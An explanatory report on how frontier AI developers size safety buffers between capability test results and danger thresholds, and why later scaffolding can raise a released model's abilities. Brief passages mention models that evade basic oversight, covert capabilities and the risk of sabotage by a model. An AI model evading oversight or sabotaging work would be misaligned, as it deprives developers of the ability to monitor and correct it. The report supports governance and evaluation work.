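# Safety Buffers for Scaffolding Improvements After an AI Model's Release

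## Why a model's measured abilities can rise after release

A safety buffer is a gap that an AI developer deliberately leaves between the test result that triggers stronger protection and the level of ability it considers dangerous. Companies that build the most capable models test them before release for a few abilities that could lead to mass deaths or enormous damage, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers have largely justified release by finding that their models could not do such things. But people keep building better software around released models, and this software can enable a model to complete tasks it failed in the developer's test, even though its parameters haven't changed. The buffer is meant to allow for this gain, but nobody has settled how large it should be or whether any fixed size makes sense while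 the software keeps improving.

### The inability claim

An inability claim is the claim that a model cannot do a specified dangerous thing, offered as a reason why it is safe to release. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, phrase it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". The claim therefore does not depend on refusals, user monitoring or account bans, since the model is supposed to be unable to do X even if all of those fail. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

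The template applies the argument to cybersecurity. The developer starts with a possible route to harm, in which the model helps a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure software as well as an apprentice security specialist would. Testing this on real infrastructure would be dangerous, so the developer uses "capture-the-flag" exercises instead, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of characters in a prepared system. People of known skill attempt the same exercises, and their scores establish what result counts as apprentice level. A developer's policy can use that level as a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. If the model scores below the threshold on the exercises, the developer concludes that the model doesn't need stronger safeguards.

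A model's measured abilities depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out the most it can do in a test. A model that fails with a careless prompt may pass with a good one. Under the most demanding standard that Goemans and colleagues describe, testers tune the prompts, attach tools such as a web browser, build agent software and fine-tune the model (train it a little further on examples of the task). They repeat this on a practice set until the model no longer makes silly mistakes and more effort brings little improvement. A statement about ability that doesn't describe this work "is really just a claim about a testing configuration", according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do.

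The claim usually covers more than the test does, though. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample wording in which the system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", which covers future software as well as today's. Clymer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Cases* that such a claim also assumes that the system will stay incapable while people modify it during the deployment period, and that the developer's testers are good enough, compared with the users, at finding ways to cause harm. A test before release provides only indirect evidence about either assumption.

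Sometimes a developer cannot claim that a model is below a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cybersecurity ability, the higher of the two levels in its policy (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company called this a preliminary assessment and continued testing before making a final decision. (It has also begun to rewrite the policy, so the 2025 wording shows its approach at that date (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).) Once a model is over the threshold, the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards and restricted access. Buffers matter for models and abilities still below the threshold, particularly those just below it.

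### What a scaffold adds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A scaffold is the software around it that provides tools and memory, runs the model in a loop, and lets it make repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" and "agent harness" as synonyms, though Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a good deal of confusion over both terms.

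In one of Anthropic's illustrations, an agent has to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. An ordinary scaffold might handle the task like this.

1. It sends the model the task, with a list of tools that the model may ask for: read a file, edit a file, run the tests.
2. The model asks to read the login code. The scaffold fetches the file, adds its contents to the text so far and calls the model again.
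3. The model proposes an edit. The scaffold writes it to disk and runs the tests. One fails, and the error message goes back to the model, which proposes another edit.
4. When the text grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold keeps short notes on what has happened and drops the rest. This is the agent's memory.
5. When the tests pass, or the budget runs out, the loop stops. The scaffold can also run the whole thing several times from the start and keep whichever attempt passes.

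The last step alone can change a score a great deal. If a model solves a task in 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But something has to recognise the success. For the login page, the tests do this. An attacker can tell whether a break-in worked, so simply repeating attempts should help in cyberattacks. Without a way to check the answers, the user can't pick out a good one.

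The other parts also contribute, but unevenly. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports an experiment in which Lin and colleagues started from an agent with only a command line and let an automatic process revise the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points and tools raised it by 3.3, while the revised system prompt on its own lowered it by 2.3. The finished scaffold also worked across four families of models, so a scaffold can improve a model its builder did not have in mind. *Harness Engineering* also suggests that, for a fixed model and set of tasks, success rises with the complexity of the scaffold along a flattening curve. Such a curve would help in choosing a buffer, but it is still a guess without measurements to support it, and a new kind of scaffold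 could do better without being more complex.

### Three ways for a test to understate danger

Testing before release may have elicited the model's abilities poorly. For example, the agent software may cut off the end of the instructions, or the tester may score a refusal as a failure. Anthropic warns that when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task. Tight limits on how much text a model can use or how often it can submit answers can also lower its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) loosened both limits, but still calls its results a conservative lower bound, partly because it used one simple scaffold throughout. More careful testing fixes many of these problems.

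Abilities can also rise because the developer trains the model further and releases a new version. In that case, the developer at least knows the model has changed and can test it again. OpenAI's policy covers incremental updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability.

The remaining possibility is that outsiders build better scaffolds and tools around an unchanged model. This can happen even if the original test was excellent, and because there is no new version to prompt a retest, the recorded score stays the same. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, group scaffolds with other post-training enhancements, which are techniques that raise a model's performance after its main training. They put the compute for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that year, at around $50 million. Some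 enhancements need no fine-tuning, and for those that do, it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A great many organisations can therefore improve a leading model, though very few can afford to train one. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, and Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list how to treat such later enhancements among the open questions about inability arguments.

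Safety buffers can help with all three problems, but later scaffolding is the only one that remains even if the developer runs the test perfectly.

### Lower bounds and buffers

Suppose a developer tries three scaffolds on a model and reports the best score, 38%. Whoever comes later can still use the best of those three, so on the same tasks the best available result cannot fall below 38%. A new scaffold either beats that figure or makes no difference to it. Write T for the scaffolds that the developer tried and S(t) for all those that exist at time t. Then

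max score over T ≤ max score over S(t),

and the right-hand side can only stay level or rise as S(t) grows. This is the sense in which a test result is a lower bound. The reasoning does assume a sound test (answers that leaked into the training data can push a score above the model's real ability), and it concerns the test tasks only. A model may do well on exercises and still fail at a real attack.

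OpenAI takes the same view of its own tests. It runs them with the best scaffolds available at the time and regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the purpose of such tests is to put an upper limit on what a model can do. On this view, a developer can set that limit by adding to the result a conservative estimate of the gains from better elicitation, and AI Lab Watch complains that OpenAI mentions no such buffer. The objection seems right as far as it goes. If a developer's policy is to act at 60%, knowing that the true figure is at least 38% doesn't show whether the model has reached that threshold. But the upper limit is only as reliable as the estimate behind it, which concerns software that does not exist yet.

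In a hypothetical case, a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60% of a set of tasks. To leave a 20-point buffer, it applies stronger safeguards to any model that scores 40% or more. A new model scores 38%, so the developer releases it without them. Eight months later, someone publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score by 25 points, to 63%. The model now exceeds the developer's danger threshold, even though the developer followed its own rule.

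The buffer would have covered a gain of up to 20 points for every model released under the rule. This model had 22 points to spare, and one released at 30% would have reached only 55%. To be safe against a gain of 25 points, the developer would have had to act at 35%, but it had no way of knowing that. It also couldn't just set a very low action line, because each point lower puts stronger safeguards on models that might never have become dangerous, and those safeguards are costly and lead to refusals of honest requests. Adding the same number of points to every model's score is also a simplification, since the same scaffold may help one model a lot and another not at all.

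Developers can build the gap in several ways. In the example, the tasks stay the same, but the developer acts at a score of 40% instead of 60%. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which testers also set easier versions of the dangerous task. The gap is then the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the dangerous task itself.

An alert threshold is a lower test result, set so that a model reaches it before the capability threshold. Reaching it triggers a response, which may be only a closer look. In the example, a score of 40% would lead to a review by outside experts and a slower, more expensive round of tests, with safeguards added only if those results were concerning. A false alarm wastes less than it would with a lower pass mark. An alert threshold also protects less, because a model that passes the closer look is released with whatever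 gap remains.

Other buffers are measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and a rough measure of how advanced a model is. The developer tries to set its warning line so that a model at that line would still need, for instance, several times more effective compute to become dangerous. Anthropic once used a factor of six. Effective compute works well for measuring how much models grow between tests, but it works badly for scaffolds, which use no training compute, unless someone first converts their effect into a compute-equivalent gain.

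A developer can also re-evaluate a model after a set period. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes a version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, that required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic explained that it counted these improvements in months because it had no metric for them. A re-evaluation interval still needs a buffer in the scores large enough to cover it. A 20-point buffer lasts a little over six months if scaffolds add three points a month, and four months if they add five. Some proposals go further and put an expiry date on the safety claim itself.

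### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a mistake matters depends on how the developer released the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers send requests to it over the internet. If the 38% model is hosted, the developer can respond to the new scaffold by adding filters, closing accounts, limiting the model to customers it trusts or withdrawing it. Clymer and colleagues therefore offer monitoring the progress of scaffolds as an alternative to a margin of safety, provided the model's parameters are secure, since withdrawing a model doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen copy.

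An open-weight model has published parameters, so others can copy it, share it and run it on their own machines. Goemans and colleagues note that the developer can then no longer effectively take it offline. Users can also fine-tune the model, which adds to what a scaffold can do. OpenAI says its tests should include fine-tuning if it intends to release the weights, and it lists such a release among the changes that can call for a new assessment of an existing model.

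Control over a hosted model helps only if the developer notices a problem in time and is willing to act. AI Lab Watch is fairly unworried about misuse of hosted models because it expects that small misuse will probably come to light before large misuse. Goemans and colleagues are less sure, because a new kind of attack could cause harm before monitoring catches it, and a company has strong reasons not to shut down a product that people pay for. Still, hosting greatly reduces what the buffer must cover. A hosted model's buffer has to cover gains from scaffolds only until the developer finds out and responds, which might take weeks or months, while an open-weight model's buffer has to cover every gain anyone will make for as long as copies remain in use.

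## Anthropic's sixfold buffer and its removal

Because Anthropic hosts its models, its safety buffer only has to last until the company notices a new scaffold and responds. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the test results that would trigger action and the level of ability it considered dangerous. Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024, but it had not chosen the figure with later scaffolds in mind, so the removal reduced protection against them less than it appears.

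### The rules of 2023

Anthropic organised the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet seem able to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised not to train such a model until its own security made theft of the model by criminal or terrorist groups unlikely, and not to release one until experts had tried hard and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

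A model met the definition of ASL-3 if it could do either of these things immediately, or after further work costing less than 1% of its training. That work included fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and better prompts. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to allow for what someone could achieve with up to $1 million. This is generous, since most scaffolds cost far less. But Anthropic counted only "the best capabilities elicitation techniques we are aware of at the time", so a scaffold invented six months later could fall outside the definition even if it cost almost nothing.

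Anthropic scheduled its tests partly by effective compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 units of computing power, using a new method that gets twice as much out of each unit as the old one. The model then has an effective compute of 20 units. To estimate effective compute, Anthropic proposed tracking how abilities grow with scale, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model's effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would have needed to predict equally well.

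Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to keep up with improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The three-month interval was needed because a better scaffold doesn't change effective compute, so the compute threshold alone would never have prompted a new test for it.

If a test triggered and the stronger security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. If the model had already passed ASL-3, the company would lock down the parameters and consider deleting them. If the test had triggered too early, leaving a gap of more than sixfold, Anthropic could write new tests and resume training. Sixfold was a target, and a larger gap also counted as an error.

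### How much was left for later scaffolds

Anthropic justified the sixfold buffer by citing the risk of overshooting a threshold during training. Models come in discrete sizes, and serious tests take a long time and are hard to run on a partly trained model. By the time testers noticed a dangerous ability, the model might be well past the level where the company had meant to stop. Anthropic therefore designed the tests to trigger early. It made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

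It is possible to work out how much room this left for anything else. Let D be the effective compute at which a model would reach ASL-3. If the buffer is the intended size, the tests trigger at D/6. Now take a model that is just below this level when Anthropic tests it, and suppose that its effective compute grows by a factor of g before release. The model's remaining distance from ASL-3 is

D ÷ (g × D/6) = 6/g.

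If Anthropic releases the model right after the test, g is 1 and the full sixfold gap remains. If effective compute has doubled since the test, the gap is threefold. Just before the next test is due, when g is almost 4, the gap is about 1.5-fold, and it keeps shrinking if training continues during the test. A model that was further below the trigger has more room, and the three-month rule might force an earlier test. Still, the same policy could leave one released model with four times as much room for better scaffolds as another.

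Anthropic expected the buffer to help after release. If a released model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious danger. It thought the buffer would make it rarely necessary to withdraw the model. This reasoning applies whether the extra capability came from a new scaffold or was missed by a badly run test. But it depends on the sixfold buffer still being available, and further training might already have used most of it.

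Other passages in the policy suggest that Anthropic had not sized the buffer for later scaffolds. The company wrote that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer "to account for pace of development of post-training or elicitation techniques". It also accepted a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model could survive and spread after new post-training improvements, because their size was hard to estimate.

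### The buffer inside a test

Anthropic had to decide which test score lay sixfold below the danger level. It gave the most detail on this in an appendix on autonomy, which listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert roughly 2–8 hours. One task was to add a feature to a software package for building websites. Another was to write a program that would spread a copy of the agent across almost unprotected machines on a test network. The model could use about $1,000 of computing on each attempt, roughly the cost of an expert for eight hours. Testers would raise this budget to allow for improvements they knew of but hadn't yet built. They would also read the records of failed attempts, in case the scaffold was at fault.

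A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the test triggered if the model passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic chose this lenient pass mark because it expected that someone could easily raise a model's success rate from 10% to a much higher one. This allowance for better elicitation was separate from the sixfold buffer.

With only five tasks, though, the result depends heavily on luck. If a model has a 10% chance on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing a task in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A model with those odds on every task would pass the three tasks needed to trigger the test about 77% of the time, so the test would miss nearly a quarter of such models. A model with a 5% chance on each try would trigger it about 32% of the time. More tasks would have made the result more reliable, and Anthropic described the five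 as placeholders that it planned to improve.

The pass mark for the whole test is harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a conservative 50% to implement the safety buffer. But it also used success on 50% of the tasks to define the autonomous ability that made a model ASL-3, so a model that passed the test had already reached ASL-3. Any buffer had to come from the tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler precursors to surviving and spreading in the real world. The gap between the tasks and the real danger may well have been large, but the 50% mark did not show that it was sixfold.

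To check the size of the gap, Anthropic would have had to test models of increasing effective compute, plot their scores, and extend the curve to a level of ability that no model had reached. It would also have had to decide which score on the simpler tasks corresponded to that level. A later scaffold could move the whole curve, and the company would then have had to repeat the work.

### Scaffolding against scaling

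People disagreed from the start about how much of a buffer scaffolds needed. On a forum in 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the gains from scaffolding were small compared with those from scaling, which means training larger models on more data. If so, a buffer designed for a fourfold increase in training would usually cover some scaffolding improvements too. His critics answered that a company's testers have limited time before a release, while anyone in the world can keep trying new scaffolds for as long as the model is available, and the danger depends on the best one that anyone finds.

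Anthropic published some relevant figures a year later, in the second version of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) estimates that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. This combined 4.2-fold growth in the compute used for training, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a 3-fold gain from post-training enhancements:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35.

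Because the factors multiply, their shares should be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, post-training enhancements account for about 31% of the growth, training compute for 40% and algorithms for 29%. On these figures, Hubinger was right that enhancements contributed less than scaling, but their contribution was not small. However, the 3-fold figure for enhancements is weak evidence. Anthropic called it an informal estimate, whereas it could cite published research for the other two factors. The figure also covers fine-tuning and every other enhancement, so scaffolds account for only part of it.

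The comparison with scaling is not the most useful one for a released model, because scaling produces a new model, which the developer can test before release. A released model can improve only through post-training enhancements. Even if these gains are much smaller than those from scaling, they can still push a model over a threshold if it was close enough at release. The critics seem to me to have had the better argument here, although their reply doesn't show how large the gains would be.

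### Why Anthropic dropped the figure

The 2024 version dropped both the sixfold buffer requirement and the 1% allowance for post-training work. Anthropic explained that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced. It still hoped to set a buffer one day, but said the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It did not claim that sixfold was too large or too small.

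The company's record supports this explanation. In an October 2024 review, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. At least in that domain, the published figure was an aspiration. Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques couldn't give confident ones. It judged the risk minimal, since abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

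The review also found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The latest round had finished three days late, and the teams had used the delay to improve their elicitation. Anthropic said that the three-month schedule had pushed the teams to test often when they should have tested more thoroughly and improved their methods.

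Anthropic therefore extended the interval from three months to six and kept the fourfold trigger. The new rules covered existing models as well as new ones, which matters for scaffolds because an unchanged model could now be due for a full assessment. Anthropic still counted elicitation improvements in months, although it gave the threefold annual estimate in a footnote to the same document.

A longer interval gives testers more time to elicit a model's capabilities properly, but it makes later scaffolds more of a problem. At a 3-fold annual rate, enhancements would add a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. The smallest gap left by the old rules, 1.5-fold, would therefore cover the shorter interval but not the longer one. In practice the change was a trade-off between these two problems, though Anthropic did not present it that way.

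### Headroom without a number

Anthropic replaced the sixfold gap with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold that it was unlikely to reach it "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic used "widely accessible" to mean techniques that a moderately well-resourced group could use without confidential information or extensive custom infrastructure.

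Testers now had to do at least basic fine-tuning and match the effort a realistic attacker would put into elicitation, including scaffolds and expert prompts. They also had to test versions of the model without the safety training that might hide an ability. They would then forecast improvements in widely available elicitation techniques and the model's performance on the same tasks at the next round of testing. These forecasts were informal, and Anthropic said it hoped to improve them enough to rely on them when judging risk.

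This standard dealt more directly with later scaffolds than the 2023 rules had. The sixfold buffer was meant for overshoot in training and helped with scaffolds only if some of it was left over. The new forecasts explicitly covered techniques that people might develop after the test. Anthropic also said it left headroom in case someone modified a model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, or stole a model and improved it in the following months. It did not mention customers who build a better scaffold around the unmodified hosted model, although the forecasts of elicitation should cover them.

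The problem is the word "surprising". The hypothetical model from earlier scores 38%, and the danger starts at 60%. Testers might forecast that better scaffolds will add 10 points before the next assessment, bringing the score to 48%, and could conclude that the model is far enough below the threshold. If someone then publishes a scaffold that adds 25 points, the model passes 60%, but the developer can fairly call the advance surprising. The developer never claimed that its original case covered such an event. A team that expects little progress will also be surprised more often, so poor forecasters would meet the standard more easily than good ones.

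Removing the number also left outsiders without a specific commitment to hold Anthropic to. In 2024, Anthropic could report that some of its tests had not established the sixfold buffer, but nobody can find the same kind of shortfall in a promise that a model will be "sufficiently far" from a threshold. Anthropic responded by putting the burden of proof on itself. If it couldn't show that a model was far enough from the threshold, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed it. Staff had to set out their evidence in a report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would make the decision. Before releasing the model, they would share the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

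These checks may improve the reasoning, but the people who make the final decision work for the company that wants to release the model. A fixed number would have limited their discretion. But Anthropic had no way to measure the number it had chosen, so decisions under the old rules also depended on judgement.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger, the six-month rule, and the standard about surprising advances.

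### From thresholds to Risk Reports

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy completely. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic dropped its promise to meet the industry standard regardless of what its competitors did.

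Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop among Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company. The change matters for a buffer because early warning is much less useful if the developer has not committed to act on it.

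Version 3.4 mentions the sixfold buffer only in its record of past changes. The fourfold trigger is also gone, and Anthropic no longer has to forecast how far elicitation will improve. Anthropic still uses a measure similar to effective compute, but now to illustrate what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would mean. If compute and algorithms each improved threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement would be ninefold, and two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold improvement.

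For some risks, Anthropic now relies less on showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections against people with basic technical training who want help with chemical or biological weapons. These include filters on what the model receives and produces, limits on who can use the model without those filters, and ongoing efforts to find ways around the safeguards. A better scaffold can still make the model more dangerous, but the company doesn't have to wait for a test result before applying the protections.

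Inability remains important for automated AI research, where it has become harder to establish. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was the relevant threshold at the time. But it said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A buffer below this threshold would have been of little use, since the company could barely tell whether the model had crossed the threshold itself.

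None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concerns cyberattacks. The 2024 version had no formal threshold for them either, and Anthropic promised only to keep assessing them. This gap is significant because scaffolds that make repeated attempts should help most with cyberattacks.

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what all its publicly released models and certain internal ones can do, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. This gives the company a regular chance to reassess an old model that has gained a new scaffold. The policy also calls for an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

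A new scaffold for an already public model doesn't trigger an extra analysis. Each Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may not appear for another six months. If someone publishes a powerful scaffold the day after the date a report describes, Anthropic could comply with the policy and still not report on the scaffold for about seven months. Anthropic may well notice and respond much sooner, but the policy sets no deadline for doing so.

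Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how the company now handles uncertain abilities. Its analysis of misalignment argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and combines this with evidence about how the models behave and how the company monitors them. The report lists as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, or might change suddenly with scale. Better elicitation could reveal stronger capabilities, but that would not by itself defeat the argument, which relies only partly on their absence.

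## Google DeepMind's early-warning thresholds

Google still has an early-warning system of the kind Anthropic gave up, but it has never published a size for its buffer. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy on severe risks that its AI laboratory Google DeepMind follows, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each dangerous level of ability. When a model reaches that threshold, Google prepares a response. Google can move the threshold if AI progress speeds up, which lets the buffer adapt but also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much protection it gives.

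### From a test result to a response plan

Google's capability thresholds are called critical capability levels (CCLs). To define one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. A model reaches the CCL for cyberattacks, for example, if it helps people with high-impact attacks so much that Google would expect additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Other CCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the manipulation of people's beliefs, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. CCLs are not defined as test scores, so Google has to judge which test results would correspond to a CCL before it can set a safety buffer below that level.

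Google's early warning evaluations each target a specific threat and measure how close a model is to the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for that threat. The alert threshold may also draw on expert assessments and other information, so it needn't be a score. Google says it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, in case a model reaches a CCL before the next full assessment.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and how much risk it poses, consulting outside experts if needed. They then draw up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards, such as monitoring, closing the accounts of people who misuse the model, and better protection against theft of its parameters. But if staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, they may move the alert threshold instead. Before releasing a model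 that reaches the CCL, Google must also make a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

In April 2026, Google added tracked capability levels for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers help with the same kinds of weapons as the CCL, and another covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight. A model would normally reach a tracked level before the matching CCL, but this doesn't guarantee a wider buffer, because Google defines tracked levels by a smaller harm and the gap between the two levels could be any size. Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks, so the alert threshold is the only formal warning for them.

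### Four versions since 2024

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version in May 2024 and promised to run the tests often enough to have warning before a model reached a CCL. Under version 1.0, the company aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 1.0 did not specify the buffer's size, but the testing interval implied a minimum. A model just below the alert threshold at one test could have almost six times as much effective compute by the next, so the buffer had to be at least sixfold to cover growth in effective compute alone, and larger to allow for better scaffolds.

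Version 2.0, from February 2025, replaced the fixed interval with a general intention to test regularly. It also said Google might test more often or adjust the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggested its "safety buffer" was no longer adequate. Version 3.0, from September 2025, put more emphasis on overall assessments that combine early warning evaluations with a wider analysis of a model's abilities and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025).

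Version 3.1 followed in April 2026 and was still the newest edition on Google's list in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026). Version 3.1 keeps the clause about adjusting the buffer. The only remaining fixed interval is for the policy document, which Google reviews at least once a year. Google ties full assessments of its models to releases, though it says it may test at other times.

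### A buffer that can move

The reason for adjusting a buffer can be put in a short formula. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of D, that scores rise by r points a month, and that the developer needs m months to run its next assessment and put safeguards in place. The alert threshold A then has to satisfy

A ≤ D − r × m.

In the earlier hypothetical example, D is 60%. If scores rise by 3 points a month and m is four months, the developer can set the alert at 48%. If the pace increases to 5 points a month, scores will cross the 12-point gap in only 2.4 months. Under Google's clause, the developer can either lower the alert threshold to 40% or keep it at 48% and shorten the whole cycle of testing and response to 2.4 months.

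With a fixed buffer, the developer would have to keep the 12-point gap until it rewrote its policy, even if the gap was clearly too small. An adjustable buffer avoids this if someone notices the faster pace in time. But a model released at 45% before the change would not have triggered an alert under the old threshold, though it would under the new one. Google does not specifically promise to revisit such a model, and says only that it "may" make either adjustment.

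Google can also raise the alert threshold. This makes sense if the original test was too easy, for instance if models can solve the exercises but are far from able to carry out a real attack. But it also lets a company respond to an alert by making the next one less likely. If Google published the size of the buffer, outsiders could at least see when it had raised the threshold and ask why. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security, but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

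Anthropic could not show that its tests delivered the sixfold gap, which is a reason not to put too much faith in a published number. Google could publish its current alert thresholds and the reason for each change without promising to keep them fixed. This would preserve most of its flexibility and give outsiders something to check.

### How the framework treats later scaffolds

Google tries to anticipate later scaffolds when it tests a model. Its testers aim to give the model suitable scaffolds, extra computing while it runs, and other aids, so that they also assess the systems people will probably build with it. This is more ambitious than Anthropic's 2023 rule, which counted only known techniques, but it depends on how well the testers can guess what people will build.

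Google accepts that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, so it says its evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder in that area than it does. It can therefore also judge a model's ability there by how much the model speeds up Google's own work. This exception seems reasonable, but for the other domains Google is conceding the point that Hubinger's critics made about Anthropic's buffer.

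The framework is weaker on what happens after release. Google runs a full assessment before first releasing a new model outside the company. It does another assessment for a later version if that version is substantially more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Staff typically look for such increases when they finish a round of post-training, the further training after a model's main training run. A better scaffold around an unchanged model doesn't prompt this check.

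Google may well find out in another way. It monitors the use of released models, may consider outside evaluations, and says it manages risk both before and after release. But it sets no deadline for retesting an unchanged model, so m in the formula above has no upper limit. Nobody can therefore calculate how large a gap would be adequate, even if they knew exactly how fast scaffolds were improving.

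The framework does include improvements in ability after an assessment among the factors that staff may consider when judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough. However, Google requires this analysis only for models that have already reached a CCL or a tracked level. It considers models below all of these levels acceptable because they "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute much to serious harm. This is an inability claim, so a later scaffold could make it false. The framework also doesn't require a larger buffer for open-weight models.

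### The alerts for Gemini

In 2025, Google reported for the first time that a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had reached the cyber alert threshold. The company thought a revised model might reach the CCL within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. This is how an alert threshold should work, since Google learned of the problem while it believed it still had time to prepare.

Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which ConductAtlas quotes, says that the newer model had stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro but still fell short of the CCL. Google responded by continuing to deploy safeguards in that domain.

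A repeated alert provides less information than the first one. In the hypothetical example, with the alert at 48% and danger at 60%, models that score 49%, 54% and 59% all trigger the alert without reaching the danger level. The first has 11 points left for gains from later scaffolds, and the last has one. Once models routinely reach the alert threshold, safety depends on how well the company can estimate the remaining distance by other means.

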